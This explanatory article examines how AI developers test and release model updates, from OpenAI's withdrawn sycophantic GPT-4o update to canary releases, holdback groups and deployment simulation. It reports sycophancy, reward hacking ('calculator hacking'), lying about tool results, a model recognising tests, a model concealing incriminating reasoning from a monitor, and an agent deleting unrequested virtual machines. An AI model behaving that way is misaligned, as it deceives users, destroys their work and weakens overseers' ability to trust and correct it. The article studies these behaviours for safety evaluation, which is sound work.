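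OpenAI ran its A/B test on a small number of users. Even if those users were typical, an average can hide disagreement among them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the chatbot they would most like to continue with. A company that followed this result would give the sycophantic version to the other 45.4% as well.

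Users also disagree publicly about sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that about 9% contained serious concerns, such as the model's failure to challenge bad decisions. Other users valued the same behaviour as emotional support. After the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

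Ratings come from an even narrower group, because most metrics of this kind count only people who choose to click. Sharma and colleagues warn that rated conversations differ from Claude's general traffic. Ratings also leave out people who are affected by a chatbot but never use it. If a chatbot discourages a user from apologizing to a friend, for example, the friend has no way to rate that conversation.

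Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used no chatbot. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one consistently felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. But they reported lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

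That difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. Participants did not spend less time with other people. The study is stronger evidence about the metric. Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the three weeks, so a company that extended its A/B test and kept asking about each conversation would have become more confident in the sycophantic version. Counting return visits might not have helped either, because these participants were also closer than users of the neutral chatbot to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. Other harms to users can take longer than three weeks to appear.

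None of the three premises fully held for OpenAI's release, though the evidence is strongest against the assumption that people prefer what is good for them. A larger A/B test would not have corrected that assumption.

### What live use revealed

Live use also exposed the fault, only three days after the rollout began. OpenAI's own tests had missed it, which is a fair argument for watching real users. But the information that exposed the fault was different from the information used to approve the update. Users can describe a fault that nobody had thought to measure in a written complaint, while a thumbs-up records only that they liked an answer.

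Lambert quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rule that "when the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." With language models, screenshots of bad responses are most useful as a warning that the metrics may be missing a fault. Engineers can then build a metric for it and find out how common it is.

Complaints are also a poor substitute for a canary release. In April 2025, they came after OpenAI had released the update to everyone, and the fault was unusually blatant. GG had been in use for about a month without a rollback, and some of the feedback in that period was praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other leaders received a flood of emails from people saying ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

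### Making behaviour a reason to block a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if an A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process and promised to announce small updates, since it had not announced this one. Some releases would get an optional "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback, which could include the written criticism that ratings leave out.

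OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, contains some evidence of improvement. It gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also graded a random sample of answers from real use during early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common in the main GPT-5 model than in GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users. The company was now measuring sycophancy directly, as well as whether people liked the model.

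OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so the low scores on fixed messages partly show that the model learned to score well with a grader, much as the withdrawn update had learned to satisfy users. Training can leave subtle flattery in place if the grader misses it. The measurements on real traffic are better evidence, but they also depend on what the grader can detect. Because GPT-5 was a new model with new training, its results don't show how much the new launch rules contributed.

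Some outside evidence supports this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a review by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns across long conversations.

OpenAI has since widened its tests. In October 2025, it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. It included mental health and emotional reliance in its standard pre-release safety tests with GPT-5.1, and added simulated multi-turn conversations before GPT-5.3 Instant. On the emotional reliance test, the Instant versions of GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 scored 0.945, 0.952 and 0.992, according to OpenAI. By August 2026, OpenAI was listing separate safety scores for the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, incremental changes of a kind it had not announced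 in April 2025.

A worse score does not automatically stop a release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 Instant even though it scored slightly worse on mental health than the October version of GPT-5, though still better than the August version. The drop may be noise, so it does not show that OpenAI broke its commitment. System cards describe models that a company has released, so they are a poor guide to how often it has held one back.

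Companies still have commercial reasons to track return visits. Lambert rejects the theory that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose. People who train model behaviour at several companies had told him that they were not considering user retention. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. Both accounts may be accurate if one group trains the candidate models and another helps choose between them.

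Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Fortune (2026) reports that fans persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-4o for a while before the company set its retirement for February 2026. In October 2025, Turley told OpenAI's staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, a measure similar to one on which HH had done well.

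## Harms that appear after the test window

A canary release can reveal only harm that appears while it runs. Delayed harm may not appear until the new version has passed every check and reached all users. Most experiments at online companies last two weeks or less, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. A person may take longer than that to become dependent on a chatbot.

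### Delayed, rare and unmeasured harm

Rare harm occurs during a test but in too few cases to stand out from chance, so more traffic would reveal it. Unmeasured harm can be common and immediate, but no metric records it, as with ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. Detecting delayed harm requires a longer test. Adding users to a two-day test doesn't help, because none of them will have used the new version for more than two days.

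| Harm | Why a short test misses it | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Delayed: it builds up over weeks of use | Repeated surveys of the same users and a control group |
| Lost skills | Delayed: users notice when they have to work without the model | Testing users without the model after months of use |
| Gradually shifted opinions | Delayed: each conversation may have little effect | Asking for users' views at the start and months later |
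| Insecure code | Delayed: attackers may find the flaw months later | Scanning the code when the model writes it |
| Dangerous advice to a person in crisis | Rare: few conversations involve a crisis | More traffic, or tests built from difficult cases |
| Flattery | Unmeasured: users may rate it highly | A grader that looks for it |

When a model writes insecure code, the flaw is there from the start even though the damage comes later, so a developer can scan for known flaws during a canary release. A user's dependence on the model is harder to catch early because it develops gradually and each reply may look harmless on its own.

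A harm can be slow to appear, rare and unmeasured all at once. Suppose an update makes one user in 10,000 dependent on the model after two months, and the company never asks users about dependence. A test would catch this harm only if it ran longer, included more users and measured dependence.

### How much exposure a short canary leaves

Suppose a chatbot has ten million daily users, and an update causes a harm that first appears after 30 days of use. The company releases the update to 1% of users for two days, to 10% for three days and then to everyone. Exposure can be counted in person-days, the number of users multiplied by the number of days.

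| Stage | Users on the new version | Days | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 2 | 200,000 |
| 10% | 1 million | 3 | 3 million |
| 100% | 10 million | 25 | 250 million |
| Total by day 30 | | 30 | 253.2 million |

The two early stages account for 3.2 million person-days of exposure, or 1.3% of the total. The rest comes after the company has finished checking. If the company had kept the canary at 1% for all 30 days, total exposure would have been 3 million person-days.

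On day 30, only the first 100,000 users show the harm. Another 900,000 have used the update for 28 days, and the remaining nine million for 25. An immediate rollback would spare both later groups if the harm requires 30 days of use. If it grows gradually, they already have most of it, and it may persist after the rollback.

A 30-day canary would delay every update by a month. At the pace of OpenAI's ChatGPT updates in mid-2026, the next update would be ready about when each canary ended, and Google advises against overlapping canaries.

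Delaying an update can also harm users. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. A month-long canary release to 1% of users would have left the other 99% with the worse model during that time. A fixed wait for every update is therefore hard to justify. Waiting makes more sense for changes to personality, memory or voice, which could affect how people relate to the model, than for urgent safety fixes.

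### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials of extended chatbot use, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

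On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Those who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers allowed for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to continue beyond the minimum, and those who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have chatted more.

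The comparison between text and voice is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned participants to one or the other. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time chatting, though this advantage faded with heavy use. Adjusting for time still complicates the result, because voice led people to chat for longer.

Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours. The researchers caution that the trial's four weeks may be too short. They suggest, but did not test, that people who rely on a chatbot for advice might lose confidence in their own decisions.

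In a companion paper on ordinary use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for three months. A small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average over all users could hide a serious effect on a few. A developer can examine heavy users separately, but it should identify them by their use before the update. The update may change how much people use the model, so groups sorted by later use would no longer be comparable.

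Studies of AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, have produced different results over different periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which participants felt less lonely after each daily session, and significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. In the 21-day trial in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being.

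These results could mean that an early benefit turns into harm, but the studies differ too much to establish that. The year-long study did not assign people to use a companion, and 63% of its original participants were missing from the follow-up.

Evidence of these harms arrives slowly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the voice mode OpenAI demonstrated in May 2024 prompted the company's first study of users' emotional well-being. The results came out in March 2025, ten months after the demonstration. OpenAI was then making a major update to GPT-4o about every ten weeks on average.

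### Signs of mental health crises

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or strong emotional attachment in their conversations each week. The totals below are based on the chief executive's figure of 800 million weekly users, which Raicu cites in *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | Among 800 million users | Among 100,000 canary users |
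|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 70 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 150 |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 150 |

The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The rows also don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because many people have these symptoms without ever using a chatbot, and a good answer may help those who do use one. To find out whether an update makes matters worse, a developer has to compare the rates among people on the old and new versions.

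Even that comparison needs many users. If an update raised the weekly share of users showing signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.18%, each group would need about 290,000 people under the sample-size rule for canaries. A canary of 100,000 would probably miss the increase in any one week. Across 800 million users, the same increase would mean 240,000 more people showing those signs each week.

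The calculation assumes perfect detection. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and that because these cases are rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the estimates considerably. Even mental health clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a model's answer was desirable.

### Gradual persuasion

Slow effects may also be small. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had one openly persuasive conversation.

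Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. This is evidence against assuming that small influences add up to a large one over time.

The covert chatbot could argue only when its user raised the subject, so the result may not apply to an update that changes the tone of every reply. A one-point shift could also matter in a close vote, since in a service with ten million users it would be equivalent to 100,000 people. But a developer worried about persuasion should start by measuring what the model can do in a single conversation, using a short test that asks people for their views before and after.

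Some effects also shrink with time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the opinion change from a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, about 8 or 9 points would remain, far more than the covert chatbot achieved.

### Long-run holdback groups

A holdback group is a small random share of users who stay on the old version for weeks or months after everyone else moves to the new one. It avoids the month's delay of a long canary but gives much less protection. With a 1% holdback in the earlier example, nearly all of the 253 million person-days of exposure would still occur. But the company would have a control group that could reveal the harm, and would still have the old version running if it needed to roll back.

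Showing more ads may raise revenue this week but lower it later if users stop looking at them. Google refined long-run experiments to study how people learn to notice or ignore ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google separated this learning from the immediate effect of a change.

Its engineers gave one fixed group of users the new arrangement of ads, usually for about three months, while a control group kept the old one. They then showed both groups the same ads, so any difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. To get results sooner, the engineers also gave the new arrangement to a different random set of users each day. These users saw the same ads as the long-term group that day but had spent the previous weeks with the old arrangement.

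Users' clicking habits changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Because of these results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

A chatbot developer could adapt the daily comparison by giving a few randomly chosen users the new model for one day and comparing them with users who have had it for a month. If the long-term users sought more emotional support from the same model, the month of use would be a likely cause. The chatbot's memory would complicate the comparison, because it would also contain a month of conversations with the new model.

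The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that running a test for longer rarely turns a good effect bad or a bad effect good. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions often involved content quality. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the control group's by three months. Flattery in a chatbot is more like these cases than like a change to a page's layout, because it can also appeal to users at first and disappoint them later.

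Early results can understate benefits too. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people stop asking a model to do things it has done badly. If a new model can do them well, a test may not show the improvement until users try them again.

A longer test can still miss harm if it measures only how often people return, since people who have become dependent on a chatbot may return every day. The developer would also need to ask people in both groups about loneliness, dependence and their lives outside the chat.

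There appears to be no public report of an AI developer using a long-run holdback, in which some users stay on the old model for months, to measure the effects of a model update. OpenAI's 2025 description of its release checks doesn't mention one. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction but didn't explain how it would measure this. The company later announced in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* that it was buying Statsig, which makes software for A/B tests and feature flags. Statsig's product supports holdback groups, so OpenAI has access to suitable tools, but this doesn't show that it uses them on models. Companies may also run holdback experiments without publishing them.

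Letting subscribers keep an old model, as OpenAI did for three months in 2026, doesn't create a holdback. People who choose to stay may be more attached to the model than those who leave, so the update may not be the cause of any difference between the groups.

Frequent updates make a true holdback harder to interpret. If everyone else gets four updates in three months, the comparison measures the combined effect of all four. The developer can keep a separate group behind at each update, but then it must run several old models at once. People in these groups also go without later safety improvements. If evidence of harm arrives after three months, returning to the old model would undo every improvement since, so the developer may have to roll forward instead.

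### Early proxy measures

Companies often try to predict slow effects from early measurements. A surrogate index combines these measurements into a prediction of the long-term outcome. Analysts use past data to learn how the early measurements relate to that outcome, then calculate the prediction for each user in a new experiment and compare the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

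Suppose that, in past data, 4% of people who sought emotional support from a chatbot on most days of their first week later became dependent on it, compared with 1% of other users. If an update raises the share of people with this early habit from 2% to 3%, the company can estimate after a week that the rate of dependence will rise from 1.06% to 1.09%, or 3,000 more people among ten million.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) states that the method assumes the update affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements, and that the relationship in the past data still holds in the new experiment. A more flattering model could violate both assumptions. If 8% of people with the early habit now became dependent, the true rate would be 1.21%, and the update would have made 15,000 more people dependent instead of 3,000.

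Past data can also mislead because they show who became dependent but not why. Lonely people may seek more support from a chatbot and be more likely to become dependent on it, whichever model they use. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which predictions from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The workshop's experts preferred proxies learned from experiments, but few companies have enough long experiments to learn from.

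AI developers already use one kind of proxy, grading a model's answers instead of following its users. On OpenAI's test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the previous version. The test gives a result before release and exposes no users to the model. It doesn't measure whether people who use the better-scoring model become less dependent over several months. Finding that out would take at least one long experiment with a control group.

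## Testing a new model on recorded conversations

A test built from difficult conversations shows how a model handles them, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. A developer can estimate that rate before release by giving the new model a random sample of real conversations. Software engineers similarly test new versions of software on live requests.

### Traffic teeing

In traffic teeing, engineers send live requests to both the current version and the new one, but users receive only the current version's answers. The engineers can compare the two sets of answers before discarding the new version's. Google notes that teeing can provide more representative traffic than artificial requests do, but is often more complicated to set up than a canary.

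Teeing is safe only if the copied requests have no effects of their own. A copied payment request, for example, could charge a customer twice. Shared storage can also distort the results. If both versions use the same cache, one may find answers the other has just stored and so seem faster than it is.

Once the new model gives a different reply from the recorded one, the user's next message no longer fits, because it responds to what the old model wrote. The developer can compare the two models' replies at one point in a conversation, but can't know how the user would have continued with the new model.

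### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI's counterpart to teeing uses recorded conversations instead of live ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the five-step method.

1. Researchers randomly choose user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. They call the part they keep a prefix.
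2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each, and calculate how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model. They check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast was.

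The forecast, *r*(X → Y), is the rate at which model X misbehaves when it continues conversations recorded with model Y. The real rate, once X is in service, is *r*(X). For GPT-5.4, the forecast was *r*(5.4 → 5.2) because the conversations came from the earlier model, GPT-5.2.

After release, researchers can also calculate *r*(5.4 → 5.4) by having GPT-5.4 answer again in its own recorded conversations. This lets them split the error of the forecast into two parts:

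*r*(5.4 → 5.2)/*r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2)/*r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4)/*r*(5.4)]

The ratio *r*(5.4 → 5.2)/*r*(5.4 → 5.4) measures the effect of using an older model's conversations. The ratio *r*(5.4 → 5.4)/*r*(5.4) measures how far the simulation differs from the live product. It would be 1 in a perfect simulation, apart from chance variation. A forecast can be right by luck if the two errors cancel, for example if one doubles the estimate and the other halves it.

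### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software first removed identifying details. The researchers left out business accounts, outside developers and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

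A GPT-5 model graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as expressing hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine covered dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The paper's main results use the April forecasts.

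The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three successive updates, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult-prompt tests did so in 7. Three of the tests' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the tests showed no change. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which rose from 53 to 89 replies per 100,000 although the simulation had predicted a fall.

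A developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and the difficult-prompt tests in 16. The simulation's advantage is smaller here than for large changes alone, although the direction also matters less when a rate hardly changes.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so half of the forecasts were further off than that. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with the median error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. This is accurate enough to distinguish a fault in one reply in 1,000 from a fault in one in 100,000, but too rough to show reliably that an update will make a fault 20% more common.

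The simulation was also compared with a method that takes much less work, which is to assume that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. The simulation was not significantly better overall. Its forecast was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three (*p* = 0.66). Many rates barely changed between the two models, so assuming no change was often accurate. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

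The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
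| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation almost exactly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a developer who assumed no change would have missed. But it gave no sign that replies encouraging emotional reliance would become two and a half times as common.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. A user who sees that the model ran a search may assume it consulted a source, when it only did arithmetic. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1.

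Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the actual release. The audit examines new replies written by the new model, so it can find behaviour that is absent from the older conversations. The result is good evidence that the method can find a fault nobody has listed, but it is a single case, and the fault was fairly common and already known to OpenAI by the time of the study.

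The simulation greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a fall of about 85%, when the rate actually tripled.

The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live product. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. The older conversations contributed less to the error. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

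An occasional error of this size makes every forecast harder to use in a launch decision, because a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be wrong. OpenAI later changed its method for the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), simulating both GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 on the same kind of recorded traffic and comparing the two simulated rates. Flaws that affect both models equally then cancel out, as they do when engineers start a fresh copy of the old version to compare with a canary.

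OpenAI also checked the improved simulation by comparing GPT-5.5's simulated rates with its real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated replies, but given the forecast for GPT-5.4, that result needs confirmation from real traffic.

To check a forecast after release, a developer must keep the measuring system unchanged. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after making the GPT-5.5 forecasts that it could not fairly compare them with the real rates. A developer can avoid this by keeping the old measuring system until it has the results, much as it keeps an old model for a rollback.

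### Whether the model recognises the simulation

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and real conversations contain fewer clues than invented ones. To measure the difference, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests. For several sets of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

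GPT-5.2 seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These results show that GPT-5.2 found simulated chats about as natural as real ones, but agents may notice more signs of a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of coding tasks in which Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but that traffic came from a mixture of models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the models. Even so, a developer can't assume that a method that looked natural to one model will look natural to the next.

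### Simulated tools for agents

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and contact other services. The results depend on systems that have changed since the recording. If engineers let an unreleased model act on the live systems, it could cause the damage they were trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to imitate the tools. When the agent uses a tool, this simulator writes the result that the tool would probably have returned. It can consult four sources:

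- the record of the original task
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands
- a database of earlier tool requests and their results
- network services that it can read but not change

The simulator can use the original record to repeat accidents, such as a brief service failure. This matters because unexpected failures often lead agents to misbehave. The record is less useful when the new model approaches the task very differently.

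The researchers tested the method on about 120,000 tasks OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 was shown a real continuation and a simulated one in random order and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time when the simulator used all four sources, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was about 42%, so a stronger judge may detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

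OpenAI has used simulated tools in three releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 appeared slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in the simulation, nearly always in minor ways. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used the simulation to forecast a rise in serious misbehaviour, and saw a rise of similar size when its staff used the model. In one case, a user had asked the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work on one. The agreement between forecast and use is encouraging, although some of the recorded tasks already came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

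OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by having it and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same 54,218 tasks. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the real improvement may be smaller, because the monitor judged the models by their written reasoning and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there.

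### Audits from public chat data

Outside researchers can't normally see a company's recorded conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published without identifying details.

Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. They were correct about which of two models was better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and when the grader couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference may be due to chance.

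WildChat can also reveal new faults. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on these old conversations at about the same rate as in real use. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents than for the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

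Researchers can also use public data to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. Both methods rated the same model as better aligned in 53 of 55 pairs.

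Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to explain this. WildChat may detect a general tendency that also affects behaviour when the stakes are high, or Petri's scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also warn that a judge made by OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Outsiders would need another company's real rates to check how well WildChat predicts them.

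### What a canary still has to catch

Deployment Simulation lets a developer measure a new model's common misbehaviour without exposing users to it. The developer can run hundreds of thousands of recorded conversations through the model before anyone depends on it, and can hold it back if the results are bad instead of rolling it back later. The old and new models can also answer the same messages, so differences between two groups of users don't affect the comparison.

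The method also avoids relying on ratings that reward a fault, because graders check for the misbehaviour directly. But the 20 categories do not include flattery, the fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update, so a developer would need either a grader for flattery or an audit that flagged it as a fault.

Rare faults are still hard to detect. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Developers could include more high-risk conversations and then correct the estimate for their overrepresentation. That would not help with a danger that arises only from a new ability, because the old conversations may never require that ability.

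The simulation covers one reply at a time. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but these were estimates of how often particular faults occur, not of how a long relationship with the model affects a person. After the first message, the recorded context includes the old model's replies, so the simulation can't show how a conversation would have gone with the new model from the start. It also can't show delayed harms such as dependence, because nobody uses the new model during the test.

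People may also bring different requests to a more capable model, and the way they use a model changes even without an update. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between successive models. Changes to system prompts may explain some of this variation. The researchers suggest taking prefixes from the most recent traffic, which should reduce the error but won't capture requests that users have not yet made.

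A simulation that runs on separate machines may also miss faults in the live servers, such as the routing error that affected Claude in August 2025. So even after a successful simulation, a developer still needs a canary to test the serving software and see how people respond to the new model.

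## What remains after a rollback

When a fault gets past both the simulation and the canary, engineers can still roll back the model. This stops the faulty version from doing new damage, but it does not remove what that version wrote, restore what it deleted, or change the minds of people it persuaded.

A residual effect is a consequence of a faulty version that remains after that version is gone. It differs from delayed harm, which appears late. An agent that deletes a file does immediate harm, and the file is still missing after the rollback. A program that slowly uses up a server's memory may take days to cause trouble, but the trouble ends when engineers restart the server with the old version. A user's emotional dependence on a model can be both delayed and residual if it persists under a different model. Each residual effect needs its own repair, which depends on where the effect remains.

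| Place | Example | What would remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history and memory | The restored model reads the faulty model's answers | Starting a new chat and deleting what the faulty version saved |
| Agents' work | Faulty code, mistaken messages, deleted files | A separate action to reverse each one, if any exists |
| Training data for later models | Fine-tuning examples that contain a bad habit | Removing the examples before training, or retraining afterwards |
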